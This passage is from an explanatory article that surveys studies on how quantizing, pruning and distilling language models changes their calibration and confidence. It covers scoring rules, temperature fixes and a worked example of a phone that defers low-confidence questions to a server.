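| BLOOM-7.1B | 46.2% → 45.2% | 95.6% → 95.6% |

All four drops in the first column are statistically significant, but they are small next to the overconfidence before quantization. Much of that overconfidence probably comes from the scoring. Proskurina and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an ending, which compounds small differences. If each token of one 30-token ending is 10% more likely than its counterpart in another, the whole ending is 17 times as likely, which looks like 95% confidence.

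They also grouped examples by the original model's confidence. Quantization changed confidence most where the original had been unsure and hardly changed it where the original had been confident. As with the hesitation words in quantized reasoning models, the same rounding error moves a near-even choice much further than a near-certain one, and flips it more easily. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove that the top answer stays first if every option's score moves by less than half the gap between first and second place.

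### Confidence on right and wrong answers

In a paper from August 2026, Yang and colleagues ran a much broader test. They compared 4-bit versions of eight models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, with the originals on nine datasets, for a total of 72 model-dataset pairs. NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no quantization samples, lowered accuracy in 85% of the pairs and raised ECE in 67%. Three ordinary GPTQ versions lowered accuracy in 76% to 83% of the pairs and raised ECE in 58% to 65%. ECE would rise in about half of the pairs if quantization had no effect on it, so quantization does harm calibration, but less consistently than it harms accuracy.

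They then separated the models' confidence on right answers from their confidence on wrong ones. Averaged over the six datasets in which every question has an answer, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.3% | 84.2% | 70.7% | 13.5 points |
| NF4 | 69.5% | 83.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 points |
| GPTQ, random question-and-answer samples | 68.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% | 12.5 points |
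| GPTQ, samples from the task | 68.6% | 81.2% | 68.8% | 12.3 points |

Yang and colleagues conclude that quantized models often lose confidence on right answers while staying confident on wrong ones. NF4 fits this pattern, although its confidence on right answers fell by less than a point. The GPTQ versions lost confidence on both right and wrong answers. More consistently, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, already modest, shrank by about one point.

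Fitting one temperature for each model and dataset improved the scores. On the same six datasets, NF4's ECE went from 0.015 above the original's to 0.050 below it. However, the comparison appears to use the original model without a fitted temperature, and fitting one would presumably improve its calibration too, so the result does not show that the quantized model is better calibrated. Fitting did not change accuracy or the number of questions on which the quantized and original models chose different answers.

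Corrections that adjust each answer option separately can change which one the model picks. In another experiment, one such method raised the quantized models' average accuracy on these datasets from 68.3% to 70.3% but cut their agreement with the original models from 82.5% to 77.7%. A developer who had tested an app with the original model would therefore be shipping one that behaves less like what they tested.

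The damage was greater when a model had to decide whether a question could be answered. On SQuAD 2.0, GPTQ versions quantized with samples of Wikipedia text agreed with the original models on only 74.5% of these decisions. When Yang and colleagues drew 75% of the samples from questions on which the original was unsure, agreement rose to 85.0%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from Llama 3.2 1B, and without it agreement was 93.6%. The same mixture did worse than simpler sample choices on the other six datasets, so the best samples depend on what the app will use the model's confidence for.

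*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that quantized models became worse at withholding judgment on ambiguous questions, and fell back on stereotypes instead.

### The verdict depends on how confidence is computed

The same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how its confidence is calculated. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter Mistral models sort 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts into five classes, such as "methods" or "conclusions". The class names are three to five tokens long. Two common ways to score a name are to add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, or to average them so that longer names aren't at a disadvantage.

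The table shows ECE for BioMistral, a model with extra training on biomedical papers, and Mistral Instruct, a general model trained to follow instructions:

| Model and prompt | Summed, 16 bits | Summed, 4 bits | Averaged, 16 bits | Averaged, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral, prompt with delimiters | 0.117 | 0.087 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| BioMistral, plain prompt | 0.104 | 0.063 | 0.296 | 0.329 |
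| Mistral Instruct, prompt with delimiters | 0.270 | 0.261 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| Mistral Instruct, plain prompt | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.157 | 0.148 |

BioMistral looks better calibrated than Mistral Instruct when scores are summed but worse when they are averaged, although switching between the two scoring rules changed these models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Quantizing BioMistral to 4 bits also lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) under summed scoring but raised it under averaged scoring. In this table, quantization changed ECE by at most about 0.04, whereas switching the scoring rule changed it by 0.05 to 0.27.

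Part of the explanation may be that averaging works roughly like a temperature of 3 to 5, since it divides each summed score by the number of tokens. The temperatures that Rasmussen and Qin fitted under summed scoring were 2.2 to 4.6 for Mistral Instruct but only 1.3 to 1.7 for BioMistral. Averaging would therefore flatten Mistral Instruct's probabilities by about the right amount and BioMistral's by too much. Rasmussen and Qin did not fit temperatures under averaged scoring, so they could not test this. They give no margins of error for ECE, and they chose the two prompts using examples from the test set. The changes due to quantization could be noise, but the reversal between scoring rules is too large and consistent to be noise.

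The order of the answer options also affects calibration. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested small models that answer multiple-choice questions by letter. At 16 bits, a 0.6-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.49. Quantizing it to 4 bits raised its ECE from 0.182 to 0.332, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model's rose from 0.240 to 0.284. Averaging the probabilities over four different option orders reduced the smaller model's ECE to 0.032 at 16 bits and 0.087 at 4 bits, and the larger model's to 0.084 and 0.086. This removed most of the apparent damage to the larger model, because a model that favours a letter changes its answer when the order changes, and averaging turns that disagreement into lower confidence. A phone would have to process each question four times to get the benefit.

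### Studies that found little harm

The strongest evidence against general damage comes from models small enough for almost any phone. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits on five datasets that Proskurina and colleagues had also used. Of the 80 resulting changes in ECE, eleven were large enough to stand out from random variation, compared with about four expected by chance. Six of the eleven improved calibration and five worsened it.

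A change that doesn't stand out may still be nonzero, so Abbas and colleagues also tested how many of the 80 changes were demonstrably small. They showed that 48 were within 0.02 of zero and 68 were within 0.03. For comparison, the 4-bit changes that Proskurina and colleagues reported reach about 0.04.

The two largest losses came from a shift in the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. SmolLM2-135M's ECE on BoolQ rose by 0.154 at 4 bits. Even before quantization, its probability of "yes" separated true from false cases barely better than chance. Quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, although "yes" is correct 62% of the time. Abbas and colleagues then adjusted the balance by a fixed amount, learned on half of the questions and applied to the other half. With this correction, the rise of 0.154 became a fall of 0.031, and Llama 3.2 1B's smaller rise of 0.037 became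 a fall of 0.008.

Users would still get the lopsided answers unless the developer made that correction, so the loss is real. The correction is a shift towards one label, which temperature scaling cannot provide. A similar shift might also explain some of the BoolQ improvements in the 2024 study, since a shift that happened to move a model towards the right balance of answers would lower its error.

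*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) also found no consistent effect on calibration, in somewhat larger models. With 4-bit quantization, Llama 2 7B's adaptive calibration error rose on some tasks and fell on others. Calibration stayed about the same or improved for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and tended to improve for Mistral models.

Abbas and colleagues tested only NF4 and one 8-bit method, so their results do not cover GPTQ or the 4-bit formats that phone software uses. They also used averaged scores, whereas Proskurina and colleagues multiplied token probabilities. Given these differences, the studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

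### Whether the weak subjects change

An app might trust its model more on history than on science, which works only if quantization keeps the order of the subjects. In April 2026, Cacioli tested this in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, using Llama 3 8B on 3,000 trivia questions at 5 and 16 bits. Cacioli used the model's confidence to compute both AUROC, the ranking score from the tests on garbled questions, and the M-ratio. The M-ratio divides how well confidence separates right from wrong answers by how well it should, given the model's performance on the questions. In theory, the ratio is 1, and a lower value means that confidence carries less information than expected.

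| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts had the lowest M-ratio of any subject at 5 bits and the highest at 16, while the ranking of subjects by AUROC was the same at both precisions. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the M-ratios at the two precisions, though the listed values give −0.20, and concludes that quantization changes this normalised measure but not the underlying signal.

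The reordering is weak evidence that quantization had an effect. The M-ratio is unstable when its denominator is small, as it was for several subjects. The program also sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one, so two runs would differ even at the same precision. An earlier 5-bit diagnosis of the same model, on different questions, put science last with an M-ratio of 0.79, but here science came first at 5 bits. The M-ratio order thus seems able to change even when precision stays the same. The stable AUROC order is more reassuring for a developer, though with only four subjects and one model it could partly be luck.

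### Resetting the temperature of generated text

When a model writes text, temperature also controls how randomly the program picks each token, so changing it changes the output. Athmaram, Ma and Rao (2026) used this in *TempQuant* to undo part of the distortion from quantization. In November 2026 they reported that 3-bit Qwen3-4B spreads its probabilities more widely than the original. The 3-bit model's choices at a temperature of 0.6 were as uncertain on average as the original's at 0.74.

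Lowering the temperature is the right correction for most tokens, because the quantized model's most likely token is still the original's. But on a small share of tokens, quantization had put a different token first, and only a higher temperature gives the original's choice a better chance there. No single temperature suits both groups, and the smaller group accounted for most of the difference between the two models.

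Athmaram and colleagues searched for the temperature and the cutoff for unlikely tokens that brought the quantized model's probabilities closest to the original's. This required only the original's probabilities on a few hundred responses, not correct answers. For a requested temperature of 0.6, the closest match they found used a temperature of 1.01 and no cutoff.

| 3-bit Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics | Accuracy | Answers that hit the length limit |
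|---|---|---|
| The original model's settings | 23.7% | 89.0% |
| Settings that Qwen recommends for quantized versions | 33.8% | 67.0% |
| Settings from *TempQuant* | 51.0% | 47.5% |

Much of the gain probably comes from fewer endless loops, since the method did not help a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama that rarely loops. The method adds no overhead on a phone, because it changes only two numbers. It brings the quantized model's probabilities closer to the original's, but this does not necessarily make them match how often the model is right.

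### Pruned and distilled models

Evidence on pruned language models comes mainly from *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 quantization and pruning methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Even mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ, removing 30% of the weights or dropping 5% of the layers, made 22% to 35% of the previously right answers wrong. The median confidence in those newly wrong answers was still about 0.4 to 0.6.

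Wu and colleagues describe this as substantial confidence in wrong answers, but some wrong answers at a confidence of 0.5 are expected. They had recalibrated the confidence scores on a fifth of the questions, so about half of the answers scored 0.5 should be right, and the lost answers come from the other half. Still, the original Llama got only 26% of the questions right, so 0.5 is well above its typical confidence. An app that warned users only about the least certain answers would miss many of these errors.

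These results also show that ECE can mislead. It tended to improve under compression, and the largest improvements came from models that had collapsed, because a model that is almost never right and has almost no confidence is nearly perfectly calibrated. Reports of ECE for heavily pruned models should therefore include accuracy.

*Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression* (Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) found that pruning harmed the calibration of image classifiers when the models were adapted to new tasks, but quantization did not. It is unclear whether the same holds for language models.

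A distilled model can inherit its teacher's overconfidence. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher averaged 74.5% confidence but 44.7% accuracy. A student trained on its output probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The researchers then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal vectors and used it as the new teacher. The classifier was well calibrated, and its student had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6.

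Older work on text generation is more favourable. *Hard Gate Knowledge Distillation* (2022) reports that ordinary distillation reduced a model's calibration error somewhat and that a method designed for calibration reduced it much further. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that the training target matters. A student that learned only the teacher's top choices was calibrated to those choices, while one that learned the teacher's full probabilities was not. These results don't show how often either student is right, because the teacher's top choice may be wrong.

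### A phone that passes hard questions to a server

Calibration matters most when software acts on a model's confidence. For example, a phone might answer a question itself if its confidence is at least 80% and otherwise send it to a larger model on a server. Alimaskina and colleagues' loop detector similarly restarted failed answers with the 16-bit model, but it was triggered by repetition rather than low confidence. Yang and colleagues warn that shifted confidence could cause systems that defer some questions to answer ones they should pass on, or to withhold useful answers. None of these studies measured a phone that hands over questions based on confidence, so the following numbers are illustrative.

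The developer sets the threshold with the original model, which is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions:

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 130 | 70 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 90 | 110 |

The phone keeps the first two groups and sends the other 400 questions to the server. The developer then ships a quantized version that gives exactly the same answers, with 77% right, but different confidence:

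| Change after quantization | Sent to the server | Errors kept on the phone | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 50 | 8.3% |
| The 0.85 group falls to 0.78 | 600 | 20 | 5.0% |
| The 0.65 group rises to 0.82 | 200 | 120 | 15.0% |
| Right answers at 0.85 fall to 0.78, wrong ones at 0.65 rise to 0.82 | 500 | 120 | 24.0% |

All four versions would score the same on an accuracy test. In the second row, the phone sends 50% more questions to the server, which adds waiting time and reduces privacy. In the third, it sends fewer, but the user sees more errors. If the server gets 95% of its questions right, the user receives 870 correct answers instead of 930.

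Lowering the threshold to 0.75 in the second row and raising it to 0.84 in the third restores the original split. No threshold restores it in the last row, because some wrong answers now rank above right ones. A threshold of 0.84 keeps 430 answers with 50 errors and needlessly sends away 170 right answers, while 0.75 keeps 670 answers with 120 errors. The same tradeoff applies to early-exit models, which also act on a confidence threshold.

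Real shifts in confidence are usually smaller than the 7 and 17 points in the example. At 4 bits, Yang and colleagues measured average changes of about 2 to 6 points, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed by only about one point. Real shifts are therefore more likely to be repairable, provided the developer sets the threshold using the quantized file, the phone's own software and questions like the ones users will ask.
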